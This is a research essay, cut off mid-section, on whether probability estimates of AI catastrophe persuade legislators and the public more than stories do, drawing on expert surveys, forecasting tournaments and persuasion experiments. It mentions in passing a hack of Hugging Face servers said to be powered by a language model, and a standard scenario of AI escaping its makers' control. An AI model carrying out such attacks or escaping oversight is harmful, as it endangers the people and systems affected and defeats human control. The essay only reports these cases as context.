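# Do numerical estimates of AI risk sway decision makers more than stories do?

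## What the numbers are and what it would mean for them to sway a decision

Researchers, forecasters and the heads of technology companies have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Some advocates of stricter rules present these numbers to legislators, officials and AI companies, hoping they will act on them. Others tell a story about how things could go wrong, point to a single incident, or bring someone who has worked at a leading company. The empirical question is whether the numbers change any decisions that the stories, incidents and witnesses would not have changed anyway. It is harder to answer than it looks, partly because people mean several things by "the numbers" and by "change".

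### Numbers, stories and testimony

A probability estimate is a number from 0 to 100% for how likely someone thinks an event is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. People informally call an estimate like this p(doom), where "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or some lesser catastrophe.

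A verbal probability puts the likelihood in words. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A reader could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 40%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano's probability of doom as 46%, under some definition of doom.

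A narrative is an account of real or imagined events, with characters, order and cause. In the standard narrative about AI, AI systems start to improve other AI systems, the cycle speeds up until people can no longer follow it, and the resulting systems are too capable for their makers to control. An anecdote is a narrative about one real case, offered as evidence for a general claim. For example, the hack of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, becomes an anecdote when a speaker describes how a language model powered it and concludes that AI in general is getting out of control.

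Expert testimony is a claim offered on the authority of the person making it, with or without a number. Hundreds of researchers and public figures gave testimony without a number in 2023 when they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

Real messages usually combine these forms. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, he was supporting a colleague who had just resigned in protest, so readers got a number, an insider's opinion and the story of a resignation together. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from such a person assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody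 has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. If Gold is right, much of the figure's influence comes from the speaker's job title. Journalists then turn the number back into a story. Axios, for example, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

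Numbers and stories also carry different information. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a case from the planning literature in which strategists at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still not helped them. A legislator who is unmoved by "10%" and asks what would go wrong first may therefore be reasoning well, since the percentage doesn't indicate which law to write.

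### Where the numbers come from

The most familiar figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. All had published at six leading AI venues, and they made up 15% of the people contacted. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question about extinction. The broadest was about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. A second version covered the same outcome only if it resulted from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

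The question about loss of control should not have produced the higher median, because a disaster through loss of control is one kind of disaster from AI and cannot be likelier than the whole class. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the doubling shows how much the wording matters. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents know AI but have no special skill at forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question came with example odds of rare events. A legislator can conclude from a median this sensitive to wording that many researchers take the risk seriously, but cannot use it to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one.

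The estimate depends as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard were asked a nearly identical question beforehand, and their median answer fell in the 40 to 60% band. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that figure from 241 language models given the survey's own wording. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and found "a very different story" from a fixation on existential threats. People who give a probability of extinction when asked may not otherwise be thinking about extinction.

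In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by running a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that by the end the specialists put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, a nearly eightfold gap. The organisers had offered money for persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

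This first piece of evidence on whether numbers persuade is discouraging but narrow. The participants had settled views and each belonged to a team, so a legislator who has never thought about the matter might be easier to persuade. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, also doubted that slow written threads could persuade people.

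Track records don't help a decision maker choose between 3% and 0.38% either. After 38 of the tournament's questions had come due, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But accuracy on these short-run questions did not correlate with participants' views of the long-run risk.

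Newer expert panels define their outcomes and dates more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds of anonymous rating with 272 experts in late 2025, and the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Individuals speak more freely, as in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which collects statements by two researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, whose figures are among the highest.

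| Whose figure | Outcome | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, slow AI progress | 0.08% |
| Median expert, same panel | The same | By 2100, rapid AI progress | 10% |
| Median expert, same panel | An AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
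| Panel mean, Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Five years, no new safeguards | 21.5% |
| Hinton, in Axios | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Irving | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
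| Williams | Human extinction | Three years, no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between these estimates comes from asking different questions. A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as "catastrophic" for Saeri and colleagues, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts it as a smaller-scale harm event. The two panels could therefore agree about every actual event, though a reader who sees one give a 21.5% chance of catastrophe in five years and the other well under 1% by 2030 might conclude that the experts are hopelessly split. Amodei's 25% is also not an estimate of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier version, which was a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

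Some of the disagreement is real. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates ranging from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and different definitions of doom can't explain a gap that wide. Nobody can settle the disagreement by checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, because there is no series of human extinctions to count. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. In the BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

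People who repeat an estimate also tend to lose track of the outcome and date it refers to. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) quotes those words in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which criticises the figure, but a few lines later writes of AI destroying humanity by 2030. Even forecasters can misdescribe their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented one result from its expert panel as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress, but the panellists had predicted what share of their fellow panellists would later judge progress to have been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

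### From attention to policy

Suppose one of these figures reaches a legislator. She may notice it and show engagement by opening the email or attending the briefing. She may then come to believe the risk is higher than she had thought. After that, she may tell a pollster or say in a speech that she supports a law. She makes a decision only when she votes, spends money, or gives something up. The decision becomes lasting policy only if it survives the next legislature, the courts, and the people who have to carry it out.

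Believing that AI is likely to destroy humanity evidently does not determine which policy a person supports. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The polls differ in date and wording, so the comparison is rough.

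The same gap appears among people closer to power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes an anonymous survey in which national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers, strongly agreed that mandatory regulation was necessary. The institute notes that this consensus has not led to broad public calls for regulation. The gap is wider among company heads, several of whom cite a risk of 10 to 25% and keep building, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out.

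A study showing that a percentage raised people's concern measures belief, and a count of views measures attention, but neither is evidence about votes. A legislator's vote for a safety bill also doesn't show that her beliefs about AI changed, since she may have voted for it because her party's leaders asked her to.

### When a number has swayed a decision

A number has swayed a decision only if the decision was sensitive to the number's magnitude, meaning that the decision maker would have chosen differently had the figure been, say, 1% instead of 10%. Hearing the number, repeating it or citing it afterwards is not enough.

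A decision maker who is sensitive to risk estimates should pay less for a safeguard when the estimated risk is lower. Take a disaster that would cost $100 billion and a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk. If the estimated probability is 10%, the safeguard lowers it to 9%, and the expected loss, probability times cost, falls from $10 billion to $9 billion. A buyer who weighs losses by their probability should therefore pay no more than $1 billion for it. If the estimate is 1%, the probability falls to 0.9% and the safeguard is worth only $100 million. At a price of $500 million, the buyer should purchase the safeguard if the estimate is above 5% but not if it is below. A buyer who especially dreads large losses might pay more at every level of risk, but still less when the risk is smaller.

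In general, if there is a probability *p* of losing an amount *L*, a safeguard that reduces *p* by a fraction *r* is worth *r* × *p* × *L*. If a person would pay $500 million for the safeguard whether *p* was 1% or 10%, the size of the number has not affected their decision. They may be responding to the existence of a risk, or to whoever gave the warning.

Decision makers who don't react to a change in the number may still be using it, because many institutions use cut-offs. A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years counts as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks and would normally trigger mandatory safeguards, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. An official with a 10% cut-off would do the same thing at 12% and at 40%, but something quite different at 8%. Testing whether estimates sway her therefore requires numbers on both sides of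 the cut-off. The national security survey came close to this by asking respondents for both the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe and the level of risk at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. For 61%, the probability was at or above their own limit. If they meant it, an estimate below their limit would change their advice. But the survey, which had 111 respondents by Cybersecurity Dive's count, recorded what they said they would tolerate, not what they did.

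Another difficulty is that when the stakes are very large, someone can reason carefully about expected harm and still make a choice that no plausible p(doom) would reverse. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety. If mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation uses probabilities but not the overall level of risk, so the result is the same whether p(doom) is 2% or 50%, provided the work removes the same tenth of a percentage point. Even a tenth of that benefit would be 800,000 lives, plainly enough to justify some mathematicians' time. Gowers in fact says he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

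Applying the test to history is harder still, because nobody can rerun an episode with a different number. Hinton's figure had circulated well before September 2026 without causing anything like the alarm that followed Hubinger's, which was about the same size, so the size of the number cannot by itself explain the reaction. Harford suggests that the timing mattered, shortly after the Hugging Face hack, and perhaps the oddly cheerful exclamation mark. Hubinger also worked at the company he was warning about. A colleague had just given up his job, and people tend to believe someone who makes a sacrifice like that. In the same days OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Without the "10%", the post might have gone unnoticed, or the words "kill all humans" might have spread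 it just as widely, and we cannot tell which from the episode alone. An experimenter, however, can show two groups the same message from the same speaker on the same day and change only the figure.

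## Experiments that set statistics against stories

Communication researchers have run closely similar experiments for decades. They give one group of readers a claim with a statistic to support it, give another group the same claim with a story about one person, and ask both groups how much they agree with it. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses of persuasion by narrative, each of which pools the results of earlier studies. Analysts who have compared statistics and stories directly disagree about which persuades more, but the average difference is small either way.

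### How a trial works and what r means

Allen, Bruflat and colleagues (2000) ran a typical trial, reported in *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence*. Graduate students wrote 15 messages on subjects such as the validity of the Scholastic Aptitude Test and women's use of cosmetics, and made four versions of each: one with a statistic, one with a story, one with both and one with neither. The four versions were kept about equally long so that none would be more persuasive simply because it had more text. The paper illustrates the two kinds of evidence with an imagined speech against drugs. The speaker could tell the story of Joan, a straight-A student who starts using crack cocaine and is in jail within a year, or cite a study of 2,000 high school students in which half of the crack users dropped out.

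The readers were 1,270 undergraduates, who earned extra credit for rating how far they accepted a message's conclusion. Messages with both kinds of evidence averaged 17.91 on the attitude scale, those with a statistic 17.58, those with a story 17.32 and those with neither 17.22. Allen and colleagues had predicted this order. But scores varied far more within each group than between groups. The standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) within each group was about 5 points, so messages with a statistic outscored those with a story by about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

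To pool trials that use different scales, researchers convert each result to a common measure, usually the correlation coefficient *r*. Here *r* measures how strongly readers' agreement correlates with which version they saw. An *r* of 0 means the two versions persuade equally well, and an *r* of 1 means the version completely determines the reader's response. Some researchers instead use *d*, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. For small effects, *d* is about twice *r*.

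An *r* of .10 therefore corresponds to a *d* of about .20. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the more persuasive version will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions were equally persuasive. That difference might still be useful to a campaign that reaches millions of voters, but it gives an advocate who has one meeting with one committee chair little basis for choosing between a statistic and a story.

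### What the pooled trials found

Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss published the earliest of the well-known meta-analyses in 1997, and it found statistics more persuasive than stories. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, cite the effect as *r* = .101, but Allen's 2000 paper gives *r* = .074, from 16 studies with 1,836 people.

A later and much larger meta-analysis did not reproduce this advantage. Xu (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, combined 65 comparisons from 50 studies with 13,113 participants and found an *r* of .016, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from −.014 to .045. If the studies are sound, neither form has an average advantage as large as the one Allen and Preiss reported.

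An average effect near zero can include opposing effects that cancel out, most likely on the different outcomes that researchers measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. It suggests that this is because beliefs and attitudes depend mostly on thinking, whereas intentions depend more on feeling. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) reports that stories in environmental messages raised both perceived risk and the intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and were more effective when they described the reader's own area.

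Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that tested people immediately after a message and again up to six months later. Stories had a larger effect than other messages on attitudes (*d* = .17 at first and .19 later) and intentions (.16 and .13), but no reliable advantage on beliefs (.02 and .11). Four of the studies also measured behavior, and stories had a larger effect there too (*d* = .15).

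The three analyses contradict one another about attitudes, but all find that stories do more to change intentions. An intention is closer to a decision than a belief is, so if the pattern is real, a number might do more to change what a legislator thinks, while a story does more to make her resolve to act. This is weak evidence on which to base advice about AI, though, because nearly all the studies in Oschatz and Marker's analysis were about health, where readers can typically act alone and for their own benefit, unlike a legislator voting for a contested bill.

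The comparison group matters at least as much. Shen and colleagues found stories slightly more persuasive in health communication, with an *r* of .063 across 25 studies and 9,330 people. But their analysis, like Oschatz and Marker's, compared stories with non-narrative messages of any kind, including plain factual arguments with no striking number in them. The result therefore does not necessarily show that stories persuade people more than statistics do, or contradict Allen and Preiss.

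Studies that compared a story with no message, or with a message on an unrelated subject, found much larger effects. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports correlations of .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, the last from only five studies. These results show that a story persuades better than no relevant message, but they don't help an advocate choose between a story and a number.

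In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) report 63 comparisons of films, television series and radio dramas with no message or an irrelevant one. The stories moved attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. In 14 comparisons with non-narrative messages of equivalent content, stories did a little better on average, but not significantly for any outcome. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of narratives may be that people choose to watch them. A trial cannot detect this advantage in engagement, because participants have to sit through whatever the experimenter gives them.

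The table shows these results as the chance that a random person who got the story is more persuaded than a random person who didn't.

| Meta-analysis | What the story competed with | Effect | Chance that the story's reader or viewer is more persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Preiss (1997) | Statistics | *r* = .074 or .101 for statistics | 44–46% |
| Xu | Statistics | *r* = .016, not significant | About 50% |
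| Shen and colleagues | Any non-narrative message | *r* = .063 for stories | 54% |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediate effect | Any non-narrative message | *d* = .14 for stories | 54% |
| Rahmani and colleagues, attitudes | No message or an unrelated one | 0.28 standard deviations for stories | 58% |
| Braddock and Dillard, attitudes | Mostly no message or an unrelated one | *r* = .19 for stories | 61% |

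The evidence that the medium contributes to the conflict is weaker than it first looks, though researchers often cite it as a further reason. Shen and colleagues found a significant effect for stories in audio or video (.086) and a non-significant one for stories in print (.048), but the difference between the two could easily have been due to chance. In the studies Oschatz and Marker pooled, the immediate lead was larger in print than in audio or video, though this difference could also have been due to chance, and Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference. Length may matter more. Among the printed stories in Shen and colleagues' analysis, those of 400 words or more had an average effect of .071, compared with .007 for shorter ones, so a two-sentence anecdote in a briefing may have little of a longer story's effect.

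Whether anecdotes or statistics persuade more also depends on the subject. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more when the audience is emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affects the reader personally. Statistics persuade more when engagement is low. The implications for extinction from AI are unclear. Anecdotes should work best on people who take the possibility seriously, because they see a severe and personal threat. People who find it far-fetched are barely engaged, which should favour statistics, but they are also the least likely to believe the statistics.

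### What is left after a day

Most of these trials measure persuasion within minutes, whereas a legislator may vote weeks after a briefing. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) tested how persuasion changes over time. They told participants about three imaginary products, each with a number of reviews, and asked how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. With no further information, the right answer was 50%, because the experimenters had made every share of positive reviews equally likely. Accurate guesses raised the chance of winning a $30 prize.

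Each participant then got a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. A statistic might be that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. Each story consisted of a single review and a description of the experience behind it. In one, Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant and vows never to return. Participants gave their estimates immediately, and 985 of them gave estimates again a day later without seeing the information again.

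At first the statistics moved beliefs more, by an average of 20.6 percentage points compared with 18.3 for the stories. A day later, the effect of the statistics had shrunk to 5.6 points (27% of the initial effect) and that of the stories to 12.3 points (68%). The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports nearly the same rates of decay.

This happened mainly because people forgot the statistics altogether. When asked what they remembered about a product, 61% correctly recalled that they had received a story and whether it was good or bad news, compared with 27% for a statistic. Only 7% could give the statistic itself. Among people who remembered both the type of information and whether it was good or bad news, the gap between stories and statistics almost vanished.

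Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar memories. Review counts are easily confused with one another, while Justin's story is distinctive. When they raised the number of products from one to three and then six, the gap between stories and statistics grew. In another test, they asked people who received a statistic to imagine a typical review to go with it. This didn't change the statistic's immediate effect, but more of the effect remained the next day. A legislator's office hears many percentages in a month, and these could interfere with its memory of a percentage for AI risk. The experiment suggests that adding a mental picture, even an invented one, would help the percentage's effect last.

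Two other findings limit what we can conclude from this experiment. *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* tested different readers immediately, after 48 hours and after a week. Statistics were more persuasive than stories, and vividly written statistics still had an effect after the week. That fits the idea that vivid imagery helps a statistic keep its effect, but not the idea that the effects of stories generally last longer. If statistics always faded so much faster, the persuasive advantage of stories should grow with time. Oschatz and Marker found no such growth across their 14 studies, perhaps because their comparison messages were complete arguments instead of isolated figures.

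Stories can also keep influencing beliefs after they are corrected. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, with or without a story, and later told them if the verdict had been about a different company. Such a verdict should have had no effect, but it still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point without a story and by 4.2 with one. Some of the extra effect appeared even among people who said that the story hadn't influenced them. If an advocate builds a case on an incident that turns out to have happened differently, the story may therefore still affect listeners' beliefs after it is corrected.

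### One victim against many

People who think stories are more persuasive often cite the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to do more for one identified person than for a larger number of people described only by a statistic. In the best-known study, from 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid participants five dollars for an unrelated task and invited them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as those who read figures about hunger in Africa. Adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced donations, whereas Allen and colleagues found the opposite for messages with both kinds of evidence.

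This result has not held up well. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of the effect found an average *r* of only .05. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 study in 2023 with about a thousand people, they found no effect. One death may move people more than a million in some settings, but the experiments give little reason to treat this as a general rule that policy campaigns can rely on.

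A story that moves readers may not change what they do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their analysis in advance) that tested two types of story, written as if by people living in a warmer world in 2050. Both types increased readers' empathy with those people, but neither had a detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy.

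### Messages about AI risk

Only a few researchers have tested messages about AI risk, mostly in small or loosely controlled studies. The closest to this question is a series of polls that the research group AI Impacts describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Around 570 Americans stated their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments and stated it again. In the main round, 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

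One of the eleven arguments was a dummy about AI making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, so much of the change in people's estimates may be noise. In an early round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom). A commenter suggests that the figure it quoted reassured many participants, a possibility that matters to anyone who cites such figures to legislators. The argument said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, but the participants' own estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The polls can't confirm this explanation, because nobody gave a second group the same argument with a higher figure, and AI Impacts calls the exercise small and scrappy. If the explanation is right, the median from the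 large survey of AI researchers, also 5%, would reassure much of the public.

Experts seem harder to sway in any direction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning and randomly gave them one of four texts: an argument by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older essay on technological dangers in general; or a neutral magazine article. The respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their ratings shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift did not differ significantly between the texts.

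Respondents rated Russell's argument the most plausible and convincing, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" in the text they had read. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only a very large difference.

At the Harvard event, the audience's median estimate rose from the 40 to 60% band to the 60 to 80% band. The average among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who knew little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

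This is weak evidence about why people's answers changed. The event had no comparison group. The speaker, Nate Soares, wrote up the results with one other person, and some of the audience may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The audience also heard an argument, a conversation and a question session, any of which could have caused the change.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether narratives about existential risk distract people from the harm AI is already doing, as critics of extinction warnings worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that readers became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence that such narratives can change beliefs, but the experiment did not compare them with numerical estimates.

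Warnings about existential risk may be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The study compared topics rather than forms of evidence, but it suggests that which harm an advocate talks about may matter more than whether they put a percentage on it.

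The strongest claim for a story comes from Engagious, a consultancy that held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that justified fear of catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, which most participants had not heard of. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants now treated future dangers as real, whereas the first groups had dismissed them as conjecture.

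This is suggestive, but it was not an experiment like the trials above. The two rounds took place weeks apart, nobody assigned people to scripts at random, and the summary gives no scores. The second script also differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The story replaced the testimony of company heads, so the result doesn't show how the story would have compared with a probability.

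In the same focus groups, participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The Hugging Face story could therefore have made them more worried without being the reason they favoured regulation. People who worry about AI don't necessarily treat it as a priority either. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) presents in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

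None of these studies gave people the same warning with different probabilities, so they can't show whether the public is sensitive to how high the probability is.

### How far the results carry over to decision makers

The people in these experiments were mostly students, patients, or members of the public paid small amounts to answer online surveys. They had no staff to check a claim, no party, and no lobbyist arguing the other side, and little depended on their answers. Officials might behave differently, and political scientists have tested state legislators in a field experiment.

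It is also unclear whether effects grow or shrink outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found that entertainment had larger effects in laboratory and online experiments than in the field. Shen and colleagues found the opposite for health stories, but the difference could be due to chance.

A number's effect also depends on whether the reader understands it. In *Posting environmental risk* (2025), numerical detail made social media posts seem more informative and more worth sharing only to people who were good with numbers. Probabilities are especially easy to misread, as when voters mistake a candidate's chance of winning for a share of the vote.

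The most serious limit of these trials is that their statistics are nearly always counts of past events, such as students dropping out or reviewers giving positive reviews. Such a count is better evidence than a single story because it covers more cases. A 10% chance of extinction from AI isn't a count of past cases, and if Gold is right about why people believe such figures, it works more like expert testimony than like a statistic. Any advantage statistics have in changing beliefs might then disappear.

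Stories about extinction have a similar weakness, since they have to be fictional. It's unclear from trials how much less persuasive this makes them, because Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they compared fiction with fact. But an advocate who wants to tell a true story about AI has to choose a smaller event, such as the Hugging Face hack, and let the listener judge how much it reveals about a larger one.

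## Experiments on legislators and other officials

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, ran a field experiment on American state legislators. With a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices, offering material about AI and an invitation to a webinar. Their preregistered study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), is the closest test so far of whether stories or expertise do more to interest legislators in AI, and they found the two about equally effective.

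### Emails to state legislators

Each office received one of six emails. The emails were of three kinds, each with one version that stressed economic and technological competition and another that stressed ethics and social effects. The narrative emails told a story, for example about Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition, or about growing competition between the United States and China. The expert emails gave neutral, factual information with fact sheets. The control emails described the think tank and linked to its website.

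Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. The ethical and economic frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

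These percentages are relative to the control group, so they can make the effects look larger than they are. If 5% of control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would raise that to 6.7%, fewer than two extra offices per hundred. The control emails also gave legislators less reason to click, since they linked to a think tank's home page rather than a story or a fact sheet. The comparison between narratives and expert information doesn't have this problem, and its result fits the average difference of almost zero that Xu found in experiments on the public.

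Schiff and Schiff write that narratives were "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured clicks, which are evidence of attention rather than persuasion. An assistant may have done the clicking, and nobody measured what the legislators believed afterwards or how they voted. The expert information was also not a probability of catastrophe, and the stories were not about extinction. The experiment therefore suggests that either form can get a legislator's office to open an email, but it doesn't show whether a 10% estimate of catastrophe would have done better or worse than the story of Robert Williams.

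Legislators may also respond differently now, because in 2021 few of them had a party line on AI to follow. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a follow-up survey from that winter, which 129 legislative offices answered, and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It reports broad support for AI policy in both parties and considerable deference to nonpartisan experts. This common ground has since shrunk as lobbying became more coordinated and debates turned to tougher regulation. An email from an unfamiliar think tank probably has less influence on a legislator who has already heard her party's and the industry's views.

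Other email experiments have had mixed results on which messages get attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials with fact sheets about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked significantly more often when the sender told a story about their own experience with substance use or their reasons for studying it. But in four trials with a fact sheet on climate change, a plain message got more clicks than versions that emphasised numbers, used emotional language or appealed to social norms.

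Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) also found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for the early childcare policies they were meant to help. An advocate who judged such messages by their click rates would miss this effect, because a story can hold a legislator's attention and still reduce support for the policy.

### Briefings on real bills

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, used measures much closer to a decision. He counted cosponsorships, in which legislators publicly put their names to a bill, and also looked at votes. He got access by working as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature, he said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022).

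In 2015 Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators one at a time. For each legislator he picked four of the bills at random, handed over about a page of research and talked for roughly 15 minutes. Because he picked the bills at random, he could compare support for the same bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he hadn't.

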